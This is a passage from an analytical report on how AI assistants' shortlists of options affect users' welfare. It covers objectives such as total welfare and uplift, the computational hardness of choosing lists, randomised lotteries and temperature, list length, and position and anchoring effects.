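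At most levels of accuracy, the menu that maximised total welfare benefited substantially fewer people than the other two. A menu can produce more total welfare while benefiting fewer people if it gives some people much more and many others slightly less. The majority's menu did fairly well on both measures.

The researchers call the second menu's objective "uplift", but it is the share of users who gain, and it allows some users to lose. No fixed menu could have satisfied uplift as this report defines it. The data contain all 120 possible rankings of the five kinds, so whichever three the menu offers, some participants rank those three last. Those participants can get a value of at most 2 from the menu. Choosing among all five kinds, they would average 2 if they picked at random, and more if they chose with any accuracy.

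The study also found that once people were accurate enough, further increases in accuracy reduced the share who benefited from each of the three menus. A person who chooses almost perfectly gets close to 4 by herself, so a menu without her favourite can only make her worse off, and a menu with her favourite can add very little. Beyond some level of accuracy, total welfare also fell under the second menu, while it kept rising under the other two. A designer who maximizes the number of users who benefit may therefore produce lower total welfare for accurate users than for less accurate ones.

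These results depend on the assigned values. The Borda count treats the step from first to second choice as equal to the step from fourth to fifth. It also assumes that a person who likes all sushi cares as much about the order as a person who can't stand eel. If the values fell more steeply after first choice, having one's favourite on the menu would matter more, and the comparison between the menus might change. The study may also exaggerate how much people's tastes differ, because it counts any mistakes in the rankings as differences in taste.

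### Sellers and creators

A shortlist affects the people who make or sell the options as well as users. In the three-type example, the other eight sellers get no customers from a fixed list of A and B. The seller of C and the type C users both want C on the list. Giving any of the other seven sellers a place would make users worse off, because nobody in the example wants what they sell.

Greenwood and colleagues studied this conflict in a model where a platform recommends one item to each user, and the user and the item's provider benefit equally from a good match. The platform maximises the smallest user benefit while guaranteeing every item a minimum share of the benefit it would get if the platform recommended it to everybody.

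How much users lose depends on how much their tastes differ. If half of the users prefer one item and half prefer another, the platform can give all of them their favourite, and both items do well. If everyone prefers the first item, each recommendation of the second leaves a user worse off. In that case, the smallest user benefit and the smallest item benefit, each on a scale from 0 to 1, cannot add up to much more than 1. For two groups with opposite preferences, Greenwood and colleagues proved that users lose least when the groups are the same size and lose more as one group comes to dominate.

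A guarantee for items can be especially bad for new users. The platform knows little about them, so it may estimate their tastes as an average of everyone else's, which makes their preferences look weak. Sending them the unpopular items then seems to do the least harm. Greenwood and colleagues proved that this can happen in the worst case, even when the platform is trying to help the user who benefits least.

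They also built a prototype that recommends new papers from the preprint server arXiv. More than 47% of the papers had less than a 0.0001% chance of reaching any user. As the theory predicted, guaranteeing papers more exposure worsened recommendations more in groups of users with similar interests. Users with little data got poor recommendations, but on average the guarantee did not make those recommendations worse.

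### The operator's revenue

The company that runs the assistant may also gain more from some choices than from others, for instance through advertising. OpenAI has published rules on this and on how one model should serve very different people.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Many of its rules are defaults that users or developers can override, because OpenAI acknowledges that they "will not work for all users and contexts". Some change only in response to an explicit instruction, while others can also change with the context or the user's history. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a default as the assistant's best guess when nobody has stated a preference.

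A default that suits most people does less harm if the others can change it. A type C user who is shown A and B could ask for something else, but she would have to realise that the list doesn't suit her and be able to describe what she wants. The experiment by Ellis and Huang suggests that people find this difficult.

OpenAI says it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does not benefit the user. The commitment is in a section called "No other objectives", which the company added in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The changes OpenAI lists for its latest update, in August 2026, mainly concern teenagers, false premises in users' questions and the model's own limits.

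The commitment excludes revenue as an objective, but "user benefit" could mean either total welfare or a gain for every user. OpenAI also says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own initiative. It wants its models to follow instructions within set limits, partly because it does not want to decide moral questions for everyone. For a shortlist, this gives priority to what the individual user asks for. When a user has not said what she wants, the designer must still decide which users the default list should suit.

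In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its free and low-cost Go plans (OpenAI, 2026). The company said the advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Ad policies* require advertisements to be clearly distinguishable from the rest of ChatGPT.

These are OpenAI's own promises, and the company concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, warns that assistants funded by advertising could be quietly optimised for profit. It suggests that regulators require independent audits, ban paid influence over a chatbot's answers and keep advertising teams apart from alignment teams.

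An advertisement can affect what people choose even if the answer is unbiased. Suppose an advertisement for an option that nobody wants appears beside A and B, and a type A user treats it as a third suggestion. Her chance of picking A falls from 75% to 60%. If she recognises the advertisement and ignores it, her chance stays at 75%, so the rule about clear labelling matters as much to her as the promise of unbiased answers. But an advertisement for C would help type C users, whom the list leaves out.

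## Finding a shortlist that meets the objective

In the three-type example, with ten options and room for two, a designer can compare all 45 possible pairs. With 70 options and room for eight, there are about 9.4 billion possible lists, so the designer needs a better method. The method that works depends on the objective. The methods below all assume that the designer already knows the user types, their shares of the population and how accurately they choose.

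### Total welfare needs only one list

A system can show the same list every time or vary it. Suppose it shows each possible list S with probability q(S), and W(S) is the total welfare when everyone sees S. The system's total welfare is then

W = Σ q(S) · W(S)

which is a weighted average of the totals for the separate lists. An average can't be higher than the largest number in it, so always showing the best list is at least as good as any mixture. In the three-type example, {A, B} has a total of 0.60 and {A, C} has 0.525, and a system that alternates between them gets 0.5625.

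This holds for the best list, but not for every list a system might rank first. Song and colleagues give the example of a system that ranks three options x₁, x₂, x₃ and shows the top two, when only 1% of users have any use for x₁ or x₂. Without noise, the system shows the other 99% nothing useful. With some noise, it would sometimes show them x₃, and total welfare would rise. A designer who isn't sure of the ranking may therefore want some randomness, though correcting the ranking would do more good.

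### Why the best list can be hard to find

Song and colleagues proved that finding the list with the highest total welfare is NP-hard, even in the top-item case. For NP-hard problems, nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

The proof starts from the independent set problem, which was already known to be hard. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines, and the problem asks whether a graph has k points with no line between any two of them. Song and colleagues turn each point into an option and a user type that values only that option. All types have equal shares. Each type ranks its favourite first, then the options joined to it, then many filler options, and finally the unjoined options. Song and colleagues then set the Mallows noise so that users confuse their favourite with a nearby option almost half the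 time, but almost never with one at the bottom.

Suppose the graph has three points in a row, with A joined to B and B joined to C. If the list is {A, C}, users who want A or C nearly always get their favourites, and total welfare is close to 2/3. If the list is {A, B}, users who want A or B confuse the two and get their favourites about half the time, so the total is close to 1/3. In general, for a graph with n points, the best total is close to k/n if the graph has k points with no lines between them, and at most about (k − 1)/n otherwise. A fast way to find the best list would therefore also solve the independent set problem quickly.

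The proof needs lists that get longer as the graph grows, but real shortlists are short. With 300 products and three places on the list, there are about 4.5 million possible lists, which a computer can check one by one. The proof also relies on users who confuse some options much more than others. In the three-type example, every user is equally likely to mistake any other option for her favourite, so the best pair is the two most popular favourites.

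### The mixed-integer program

For longer lists, Song and colleagues wrote the problem as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Standard software can solve such programs and prove that no better answer exists, although this may take a long time.

The inputs are each type's share of users, its true ranking, its accuracy and the values it places on the options. Each option has an unknown that equals 1 if the option is on the list and 0 if it isn't. The program must also include the probability that each type picks each listed option, which is the difficult part because 20 options have more than two quintillion possible rankings.

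Under Mallows noise, we can avoid going through every possible ranking. We can build a noisy ranking with the right probabilities by taking the options in their true order and inserting them one at a time. The t-th option goes into position s, out of the t positions then available, with a probability proportional to exp(−φ(t − s)), so it is most likely to go at the bottom, its correct place. The program only has to track the highest listed option and its position. When an unlisted option is inserted above that option, its position moves down by one. When a listed option is inserted above it, the new option becomes the highest. The highest listed option after the last insertion is the user's pick.

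The three-option user from earlier, for whom exp(−φ) = 1/2, shows how this works when the list is x₁ and x₃.

- x₁ goes in first.
- x₂ goes above x₁ with probability 1/3 and below it with probability 2/3.
- x₃ goes to the top with probability 1/7, to the middle with probability 2/7 and to the bottom with probability 4/7.

If x₁ is at the top when x₃ arrives, x₃ overtakes it with probability 1/7. If x₁ is second, x₃ overtakes it with probability 3/7. The user therefore picks x₃ by mistake with probability 2/3 · 1/7 + 1/3 · 3/7 = 5/21, or about 24%, which matches the result of listing all six rankings.

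The program's constraints link these probabilities to the choice of list. Each user type has its own copy of them, because each has its own ranking. One more constraint has to fix the number of listed options at k. (The published program leaves this line out, but the tests, which used lists of two, four, six and eight options, must have included it.) The software then maximises

Σᵢ pᵢ Σⱼ vᵢⱼ · Pᵢ(j)

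where pᵢ is the share of type i, vᵢⱼ is the value of option j to that type, and Pᵢ(j) is the probability that a user of that type picks it. The output is a list.

Song and colleagues timed the program in two sets of tests. With 20 options and up to 720 user types, the slowest run took about 170 seconds. With up to 70 options and two user types, it took about 40 seconds. The time grew in proportion to the number of user types.

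The paper concludes that the best list can be found efficiently in practice, but its tests were fairly easy. Choosing eight options from twenty allows only 125,970 lists, few enough to check individually. In the tests with 70 options, the two types disagreed only about the positions of two options. Neither case involved the complicated preferences used in the hardness proof. A run time of nearly three minutes is also too long for someone waiting for a draft reply, but acceptable for a default list that the designer works out in advance.

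### Methods from retail

Shops have a similar problem when they decide which products to offer. Researchers call it assortment optimisation, and the usual aim is to maximise expected revenue or profit. In *Assortment Optimization Under the Mallows model*, Desir, Goyal and colleagues (2016) studied customers whose preferences follow a mixture of Mallows models. They found a formula for computing the choice probabilities quickly and used it in a compact mixed-integer program.

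Song and colleagues adapted that program by changing the quantity to be maximised, because the benefit of an option on a shortlist depends on who picks it, whereas a shop earns the same from a product whoever buys it. They also removed the need to guess one product that belongs on the list, which had required the original method to repeat the calculation for each possible guess.

The retail literature also covers the Plackett-Luce model, under the name multinomial logit. If all customers follow one such model, the best assortment is easy to find. If different groups follow different models, the problem is NP-hard, with or without a limit on the number of products. Still, *A Conic Integer Programming Approach to Constrained Assortment Optimization* (2017) reports that commercial software can solve large instances with such a limit if the problem is formulated as a conic integer program.

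When the best shortlist is too hard to compute, a designer might settle for one that is provably close. But for a shop with n products, even guaranteeing much more than 1/n of the best revenue is NP-hard in general, according to *Assortment optimisation under a general discrete choice model* (2016). *Assortment Optimization under Logit-Based Multi-Purchase Choice Models* (2026) proves a similar limit for customers who may buy several products, again starting from the independent set problem. Under Mallows noise, however, Rieger and Segev's *Quasi-polynomial time approximation schemes for assortment optimization under Mallows-based rankings* (2024) gives methods that come close to the best revenue in a time that grows only somewhat faster than a polynomial.

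Total welfare is in one respect easier to approximate than revenue. Adding a cheap product can lower a shop's revenue by drawing customers away from a more profitable one, but adding an option to a shortlist never lowers users' benefit if they make no mistakes. The designer can then start with an empty list and keep adding whichever option raises total welfare most. By a classical result, this method achieves at least 63% of the best possible total. The guarantee fails if users make mistakes, because an extra option can then mislead them.

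Simulation is probably the most flexible approach. In *Assortment Optimization and the Sample Average Approximation*, Khalid and Sturt (2025) draw a large sample of simulated customers, each with one ranking, and find the best assortment for that sample. They report that their algorithms can be more than 20 times faster in realistic settings with thousands of products and samples. A designer could similarly simulate users, giving each one a noisy ranking that determines their choice and true values for scoring the result. This would work with any model of mistakes that a computer can simulate, including ones in which people fall for the same bad option every time.

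### Whether every type can gain

A designer who has adopted uplift has to know whether any system can achieve it. Song and colleagues proved that deciding this is also NP-hard for systems in which the designer can choose both the true ranking and the level of Mallows noise.

This proof uses the vertex cover problem, which asks whether k points of a graph can include at least one end of every line. Each point becomes an option, and each line becomes a user type that values only the options at its two ends, both equally. These users choose so accurately on their own that the list makes them worse off unless it nearly always contains one of their two options. A list that benefits everyone therefore has to include an end of every line.

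Song and colleagues also say that the problem remains hard when the list's length, k, is fixed. Their proof doesn't establish this, because it requires k to grow with the graph. If k is fixed at three, for example, a computer can quickly check every set of three points. The proof leaves open how hard it is to find a suitable ranking and noise level for a short list.

Checking a system that already exists is easier. For each possible list, the designer calculates how often the system shows it and what each type would get from it, then adds up the results and compares them with what each type gets by choosing alone. With 20 options and three places, there are 1,140 lists to go through. If the system has Mallows noise, it shows a list with a probability proportional to

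exp(−φ · sum of the listed options' places in the system's ranking)

so a list becomes less likely as its options come from further down.

### Two cases in which uplift is easy

Every type of user gains if the system is as accurate as the users and ranks the options they value in the same order as they do. The list must have at least two options and leave at least one out. The system and the users may disagree about options that are worthless to the users. This result extends the earlier one by Donahue and colleagues to longer lists and to users who value more than one option.

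This works because the system's errors are independent of the user's. A user who chooses alone in effect makes her own shortlist, the top two options in her noisy ranking, and picks the first. If her top two in the three-option example are x₁ and x₃, she has overrated x₃ by placing it above x₂, which makes it more likely that she has also placed it above x₁. She picks x₁ in only 67% of such cases. If the system makes the same mistake and shows her x₁ and x₃, she picks x₁ 76% of the time, because its mistake doesn't make her more likely to overrate x₃.

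This case is of limited use for a diverse population because all the types would have to rank everything they value in the same order.

The other easy case is the top-item case when every type's favourite fits on the list. The designer shows exactly those favourites, provided that at least one option is nobody's favourite. Everyone gains, because the list leaves out only options worthless to them. This list also has the highest total welfare of any fixed list that achieves uplift, because leaving out a favourite would give one type nothing, and adding any other option could only mislead people. In the three-type example, the list would need a third place.

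The result depends on each user valuing only one option. A user who also likes her second choice can be worse off with a list that leaves it out.

### Using a lottery over lists

If the favourites don't all fit on one list, showing different lists on different occasions can help. In the three-type example, no fixed pair achieves uplift. Suppose the system instead shows {A, B} 60% of the time and {A, C} 40% of the time. Type A users always see their favourite and get 0.75 on average. Type B users get 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, and type C users get 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. All three do better than the 0.25 they would get alone, and total welfare falls only from 0.60 to 0.57.

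If the system shows {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C} equally often, each type sees its favourite two thirds of the time and gets 0.50. Total welfare is then 0.50, and no lottery over pairs does better for the type that benefits least.

A designer can find the best lottery by solving a linear program, which is much easier than a mixed-integer program of the same size because none of the unknowns has to be a whole number. The unknowns are the probabilities q(S), and the program is

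maximise Σ q(S) · W(S)

subject to Σ q(S) · uᵢ(S) ≥ aᵢ + δ for every type i

where uᵢ(S) is what type i gets from list S, aᵢ is what it gets alone, and δ is the smallest gain that the designer will accept. The probabilities must also add up to 1. With δ = 0.05, the answer in the three-type example is the 60/40 lottery. As δ approaches zero, total welfare approaches 0.575. The solution never needs more lists than the number of types plus one. For short lists, then, it is easy to find out whether some lottery achieves uplift, even though it may be hard to say whether a noisy ranking does.

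A lottery would also reduce the welfare lost to the guarantee in the six-option simulation from the previous section. With a probability just over 62.5%, the assistant would show the best fixed list that helps everyone, and otherwise it would show the list with the highest total welfare. This would be enough for every type to gain, and total welfare would be about 0.968, compared with 0.955 for the fixed list alone.

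Song and colleagues illustrate the general point with three types of user, who have different favourites and choose almost at random, and a system that shows two options. Without noise in the system's ranking, one type never sees its favourite. With enough noise, each favourite ranks first at least one time in eight, and a user who sees her favourite picks it at least half the time. She gets it at least one time in 16, so she does better than she would choosing alone if there are more than 16 options. They link this to other work that favours randomising for fairness, including a 2024 argument by Jain, Creel and Wilson about allocating scarce resources.

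### What a lottery can't do

Song and colleagues expect that a small amount of noise will often be enough. They argue that users who want the added option will usually pick it when it appears, and that other users will usually ignore it.

The better users choose alone, the more often their favourite option has to appear. A type C user gets her favourite 25% of the time alone and 75% of the time when it is on the list, so it must appear on more than a third of the lists. This holds whether type C makes up 20% of the population or 1%. The accurate three-option user in the earlier table gets her favourite 90% of the time alone and at most 98% of the time from a pair, so it would have to appear about 92% of the time. So small amounts of noise are enough only for people who choose badly alone.

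By the same calculation, a lottery can serve at most five types with different favourites if every list has two places and each favourite must appear on more than a third of the lists.

The other users can ignore the added option, but they lose the option it replaces. If that option was of little use to them, they lose little. In the three-type example, C replaces B, and type B users lose 0.75 each time.

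A lottery also guarantees a gain only on average. With the 60/40 lottery, a type C user sees a list without her favourite more often than not, and then she would have been better off choosing alone. Over ten lunches, she can expect to get her favourite three times instead of two and a half, which may make the lottery worthwhile. The average gain matters less for a choice she makes only once, such as where to go on honeymoon.

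The system also has to draw a new list each time. If it draws once for each user and keeps the result, 60% of type C users will never see C. A designer might still report that type C gains on average, but most type C users would be permanently worse off. The drawback of redrawing is that a user who comes back for a product she saw yesterday may not find it.

### Temperature as a lottery

Language models already vary their answers at random. When a model writes, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. If a setting called temperature is zero, the model always picks the most likely piece. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more equal. Song and colleagues see their result as a reason for the positive temperature that many generative tools use by default.

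Raising the temperature also gives unwanted options a better chance, however. Suppose the system in the three-type example ranks A, B and C first, followed by the other seven options, and has Mallows noise. C rarely makes the list when there is little noise, and unwanted options crowd it out when there is a lot. By the formula for the probability of a list, C appears most often when φ is about 0.57, but still on slightly less than a third of the lists. Type C users then get 0.2498, just short of the 0.25 they would get alone. Changing the ranking doesn't help, because one of the three favourites always has to be third or lower. No level of Mallows noise therefore achieves uplift here, although a simple lottery between two lists does.

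The result depends on the kind of noise. If the system fills its two places by drawing options without repeats, in proportion to the number of users who favour them (a Plackett-Luce system), it never shows the seven unwanted options.

| How the system chooses its pair | Type A | Type B | Type C | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system (choosing alone) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| {A, B} 60% of the time, {A, C} 40% | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
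| Draws in proportion to popularity | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Mallows noise, at the best level for type C | 0.51 | 0.39 | just under 0.25 | 0.42 |

A language model would behave like the system in the third row only if its probabilities matched the options' popularity, and a designer can't assume that they do. Using temperature to vary the list also affects the wording of the answer and can introduce errors. A safer design would draw the list by an explicit lottery and have the model describe the chosen options at a low temperature.

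Song and colleagues also suggest adjusting the temperature to the situation, but they give opposite advice in two versions of their paper. In the longer version, they recommend a lower temperature where people's opinions are more diverse, which contradicts their own result that noise helps because users have different favourites. In the conference version, they recommend a lower temperature where opinions roughly agree and a higher one where opinions are more diverse. This fits the result, and the sentence in the longer version is probably missing a few words.

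Even the corrected advice applies only if the designer wants every type to gain. A designer maximising total welfare needs no noise, however much users disagree. Diversity also doesn't reliably indicate when noise helps with uplift. In the top-item case, a fixed list is better if users have different favourites but all of them fit on the list. In an example like this one, if there are six or more favourites for two places, no amount of randomness will make every type better off.

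## How long the shortlist should be and in what order

In the three-type example, adding a third option would let the list include every type's favourite. A longer list is more likely to contain what a user wants, but it also gives her more options to pick by mistake.

### One more option

When the list is {A, B, C}, each user sees her favourite beside two other options and picks it with probability 3/5. The next table shows the best list of each length up to three, then the effect of adding options that nobody wants.

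| Options shown | Type A (50%) | Type B (30%) | Type C (20%) | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.60 |
| A, B and C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A, B, C and one unwanted option | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A, B, C and three unwanted options | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| All ten | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The shortlist {A, B, C} has the same total welfare as {A, B}, and every type does better than it would alone. A designer with room for three options therefore doesn't have to choose between the two objectives. A fourth option lowers everyone's benefit to 0.50.

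The tie between two and three options depends on how accurate the users are. Suppose a user's favourite has a weight of w, and every other option has a weight of 1. If a list of k options already includes the favourites of a share s of users, adding the favourite of a further share p raises total welfare only if

p > s / (w + k − 1)

With w = 3, adding C to {A, B} raises the total only if type C's share of users exceeds 0.8/4, or 20%. Its share is exactly 20%, so adding C leaves the total unchanged. If users were more accurate, with w = 9, adding C would raise the total from 0.72 to 0.82. If they were less accurate, with w = 2, it would lower the total from 0.53 to 0.50. Longer lists therefore suit people who choose accurately, provided that each added option is somebody's favourite.

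The calculation leaves out the effort of reading the list. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), a compilation of design guidance, advises against offering too many options because people have to evaluate each one before they choose. This is a reason to make the list a little shorter than the calculated length.

### Why a second option can help

In the example, the designer knows what each type wants. When the system may be wrong about a user's favourite, a second option also lets her correct it. Donahue and colleagues explain the benefit by comparing good events with bad ones. In a good event, the best option is on the list but not ranked first, and the user picks it. In a bad event, the system ranks the best option first, but the user picks another.

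Every good event has exactly one matching bad event. We find it by swapping the option that the system wrongly ranked first with the best option, in both the system's ranking and the user's. Suppose the system ranks three options x₃, x₁, x₂ and the user ranks them x₂, x₁, x₃. The system shows x₃ and x₁, and she correctly picks x₁, the best option. After the swap, the system's ranking is x₁, x₃, x₂ and hers is x₂, x₃, x₁. She sees the same two options and wrongly picks x₃.

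Good and bad events are therefore equal in number, whatever the length of the list, so a list helps only if the good events are more likely. With Mallows noise and a list of two, the swap that turns a good event into its matching bad one corrects one wrong pair in the system's ranking, making that ranking more likely. It also adds at least one wrong pair to the user's ranking, making hers less likely. If the system and the user are equally accurate, the second effect is at least as large as the first, so no bad event is more likely than its matching good event.

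Some good events are much more likely than their matches. If the user has the correct order, x₁, x₂, x₃, and the system again has x₃, x₁, x₂, the swap reverses her ranking, adding three wrong pairs, and removes one wrong pair from the system's. For the three-option user from earlier, each wrong pair halves the probability, so this good event is four times as likely as its match. Over all possible rankings, good events make up 20% of her choices and bad events 17%, so an equally accurate system raises her chance of getting her favourite from 57% to 60%.

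### When one is more accurate than the other

If the user and the system differ in accuracy, it matters which is more accurate. Suppose one of them, working alone, would find the best of three options 57% of the time and the other 64%, and the system shows the user two of the three.

| | User alone | System alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user is more accurate | 64.1% | 57.1% | 64.4% |
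| The system is more accurate | 57.1% | 64.1% | 62.3% |

An accurate user gains slightly from a less accurate system's help, but an accurate system does worse when a less accurate user makes the final choice. Donahue and colleagues point out that a fairly accurate system almost always includes the best option in the shortlist, so making it more accurate changes little, whereas a more accurate user is more likely to pick that option whenever it is there.

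With three options and a list of two, a user provably gains from a less accurate system if its accuracy parameter φ is at least 1/1.3 of hers and no more than 0.3 below hers. When the system is more accurate than the user, a much smaller gap is enough to remove the benefit of combining them. Once the system's φ is at least 1 and exceeds the user's by 0.15, the two together never do better than the system alone. Simulations with ten options and normally distributed errors showed the same asymmetry.

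In the second row of the table, the user still does better than she would choosing alone, so the list satisfies uplift for her. She would do even better if she always took the system's first suggestion. But always taking the first suggestion is only safe when the system shares the user's true ranking, as it might when she wants the fastest route. A type C user who did this with a list headed by A would never get her favourite.

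### When users follow the system's order

The benefit of a second option depends on the user making up her own mind. Donahue and colleagues add anchoring on the system's order to the Mallows model with a weight w between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the w above):

P(s) = exp(−φ · [(1 − w) · d(s, r) + w · d(s, a)]) / Z

As before, r is the true ranking and d is the number of pairs that two rankings order differently. The new term, a, is the order the system produced this time, including its mistakes. The user ignores that order at w = 0, while at w = 1 she treats it as the truth and makes her own random errors around it.

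For the three-option user and an equally accurate system that shows two options, the formula gives these results:

| Anchoring weight | How often she gets her favourite |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 1/4 | 57% |
| 1/2 | 54% |
| 1 | 48% |
| Choosing alone | 57% |

A weight of only 1/4 removes the whole benefit. At a weight of 1, she picks the system's first option two thirds of the time and its second one third of the time, regardless of which option is her favourite. She therefore overrides the system's correct answers more often than she corrects its mistakes.

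Donahue and colleagues proved that a fully anchored user choosing from a list of two or more options always does worse than the system alone, however accurate the user and the system are. In simulations with five options, partly anchored users did better than both the user alone and the system alone only if the anchoring was weak or the list was short. With strong anchoring, the best list can be a single option. A designer who expects people to follow the system's order therefore has another reason to keep the list short.

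The user and the system can also make the same mistakes because they rely on the same information, such as misleading reviews. Hiding the system's order doesn't help with this.

When users want different things, the order of the list also favours some users over others. Suppose that in the three-type example, being first doubles an option's weight.

| Order of A, B and C | Type A | Type B | Type C | Total welfare |
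|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order has no influence | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A always first | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| C always first | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| First place at random | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Putting the most popular option first gives the highest total welfare, and the users who want something else pay for it.

### How strong position effects are

Recent experiments have found different effects of order on people's choices. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), people chose from 48 songs listed in random order, and position affected their choices more than it affected those of most AI agents. In the consumer-choice experiments of *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), order shifted people's choices by only 4 percentage points, and the effect was not statistically significant.

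Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, had 348 people choose 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from a catalogue of 150. Participants saw the catalogue in random order, in an order chosen by ChatGPT, or in an order ChatGPT personalised for them. The order made almost no difference to how unusual or varied their choices were. But the study did not measure whether people were happier with what they chose, and everyone could see all 150 items. Someone filling a watchlist also has less reason to stop at the first good item than someone who wants a single film for tonight.

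Data from real platforms are hard to interpret because good options usually come first. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports that users of a platform for short-term work were about 10 percentage points less likely to mark the sixteenth recommendation as a favourite than the first. The platform had not randomised the order, so the paper presents this difference as descriptive, not as an effect of position.

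None of these studies tested a shortlist that an AI assistant drew up for one purchase, the case that matters most here. A designer can't assume that the anchoring weight is zero, but the evidence doesn't show that it is typically as large as 1/4.

The order in which an assistant ranks options can be partly arbitrary. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) varied the order in which language models read a list of five hotels. On average, the models recommended the fifth hotel 3.7 percentage points less often than the first, and for one older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the advantage of the first position was about 26 points. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, 13 of 17 models were sensitive to order when the products were otherwise matched, and they usually favoured the one they viewed second. A user who trusts an assistant's first suggestion may therefore be relying on the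 order in which a database listed the options. The designer can reduce this effect by running the model on several random orders and combining the results.

### Shuffling, unordered display and asking first

Shuffling the list stops any one option from always benefiting from first place. In the last table, it gives every type 0.58. People still favour whatever comes first, but shuffling makes that influence random, which is why every type gets slightly less than 0.60. Shuffling also removes the useful information in the system's order when that order is good. A user who returns to a list may be confused if the order has changed, so the designer should shuffle once for each request and then keep the order.

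An unordered display, such as a row of cards or a comparison table, avoids suggesting that the first option is the best. If it worked perfectly, it would restore the 0.60. In practice, something still has to be at the top or on the left, and a voice assistant has to name one option first. Designers should therefore shuffle an unordered display too.

Another remedy is to let the user form a view before she learns the system's. The best evidence for this comes from *First Impressions* (2026), an experiment with AI summaries and user reviews of products. Participants' attitudes and intentions to buy shifted further toward what they read when the AI summary came first. The summary had much more influence before the reviews than after them, while the reviews had the same influence in either order. This suggests that people who have already seen other evidence are harder to anchor, although the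 result may not apply to shortlists, since the experiment tested summaries.

The assistant could show the shortlist without a recommendation, let the user make a provisional choice, and only then reveal which option it ranked first. This is probably better than asking her to describe what she wants, which people in Ellis and Huang's experiment found difficult. It takes an extra step, so it is better suited to choosing a laptop than to choosing a reply to an email.

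*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* recommends listing the most likely option first and, where it makes sense, selecting it by default. This is good advice when people want the same thing and the system is more accurate than they are. When their tastes differ and the designer wants every type of user to benefit equally, shuffling is fairer, though it reduces total welfare by about 0.04 in the example.

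### Variety for someone who will use one option

Length and order matter less if the options are all alike. In *Reconciling the Accuracy-Diversity Trade-off in Recommendations*, Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2024) score a list in two ways. Accuracy is the share of listed items the user likes. They also measure the chance that the list contains at least one item the user likes, because someone who will watch only one film needs only one good option.

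They give the example of a viewer who is in the mood for comedy 80% of the time and for action 20% of the time. She likes only films of the genre she is in the mood for, and each of those with probability q. The most accurate list contains only comedies, but it fails her whenever she wants action. The chance that she likes at least one film is

1 − 0.8 · (1 − q)^c − 0.2 · (1 − q)^a

where c is the number of comedies and a the number of action films. Each extra comedy helps less than the one before, because it matters only if she disliked all the others.

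Peng and colleagues proved that as the list gets longer, the best list approaches equal numbers from each genre, no matter how much the viewer prefers one of them. This is surprising, but we can infer little about short lists from it. The table shows the best lists for q = 0.5.

| Places | Best list | Chance she likes at least one film | Same chance with comedies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 comedies | 60% | 60% |
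| 4 | 3 comedies, 1 action | 80% | 75% |
| 10 | 6 comedies, 4 action | 98% | 80% |
| 20 | 11 comedies, 9 action | 99.9% | 80% |

The best list always has about two more comedies than action films. This difference is small on a list of 20, but it would fill a list of two. With two places, one film of each genre is better only if q is above 0.75, because a second comedy then adds little.

If genres differ in reliability, a long list should contain more films from the less reliable ones. The researchers compare this to supermarkets, which give ice cream more space than milk although more people buy milk. Almost any carton of milk will satisfy someone who wants milk, but people are choosier about ice cream.

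Variety is also less useful to people who will use most of the list. One of the paper's simulations had a ten-item list and a viewer who prefers one genre 70% of the time. The best list had six items from that genre if she would watch only one item, and all ten if she would watch five or more.

Peng and colleagues also tested the idea on data from Goodreads, a site where readers record books. For each of 206 readers, they compared the books closest to the reader's overall taste with a more varied list, which contained a close match for each of ten books the reader had chosen before. The books on the varied list matched the reader's other choices less well on average, but the best match among them was closer. The researchers calculated these matches from the data, so the test doesn't show what readers would have thought of the lists.

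The same formula applies if 80% of users always want comedy and 20% always want action. A designer who fills the list with options close to the average taste may then give nobody what they want. In the three-type example, a list of three compromise options that every user valued at 0.5 would give everyone 0.50, compared with 0.60 from {A, B, C}.

If users made no mistakes, {A, B, C} would give them a value of 1, more than any compromise could. The model Peng and colleagues use assumes that a user always finds an item she likes if it is on the list, so it overstates the benefit of variety for people who choose badly. In the example, compromise options are better when everyone values them at more than 0.60.

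### Generative curation

A system often has data on only some of what makes an option good. It may have a house's price and size but be unable to predict whether a buyer will like its style. In *Balancing Optimality and Diversity*, Li and Zhu (2024) propose a method called generative curation for such cases. They divide an option's value into a part the system can measure and a part it can't. The system generates several options that score well on the measurable part, and the user picks the one she likes best overall.

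If the measured scores are close together, the expected value of her pick is approximately

average measured score + expected highest unmeasured value on the list

The error is at most 2δ, where δ describes the typical spread of the measured scores. A good list therefore needs options that differ in ways the user might care about, and options that look different to the system may not differ in those ways.

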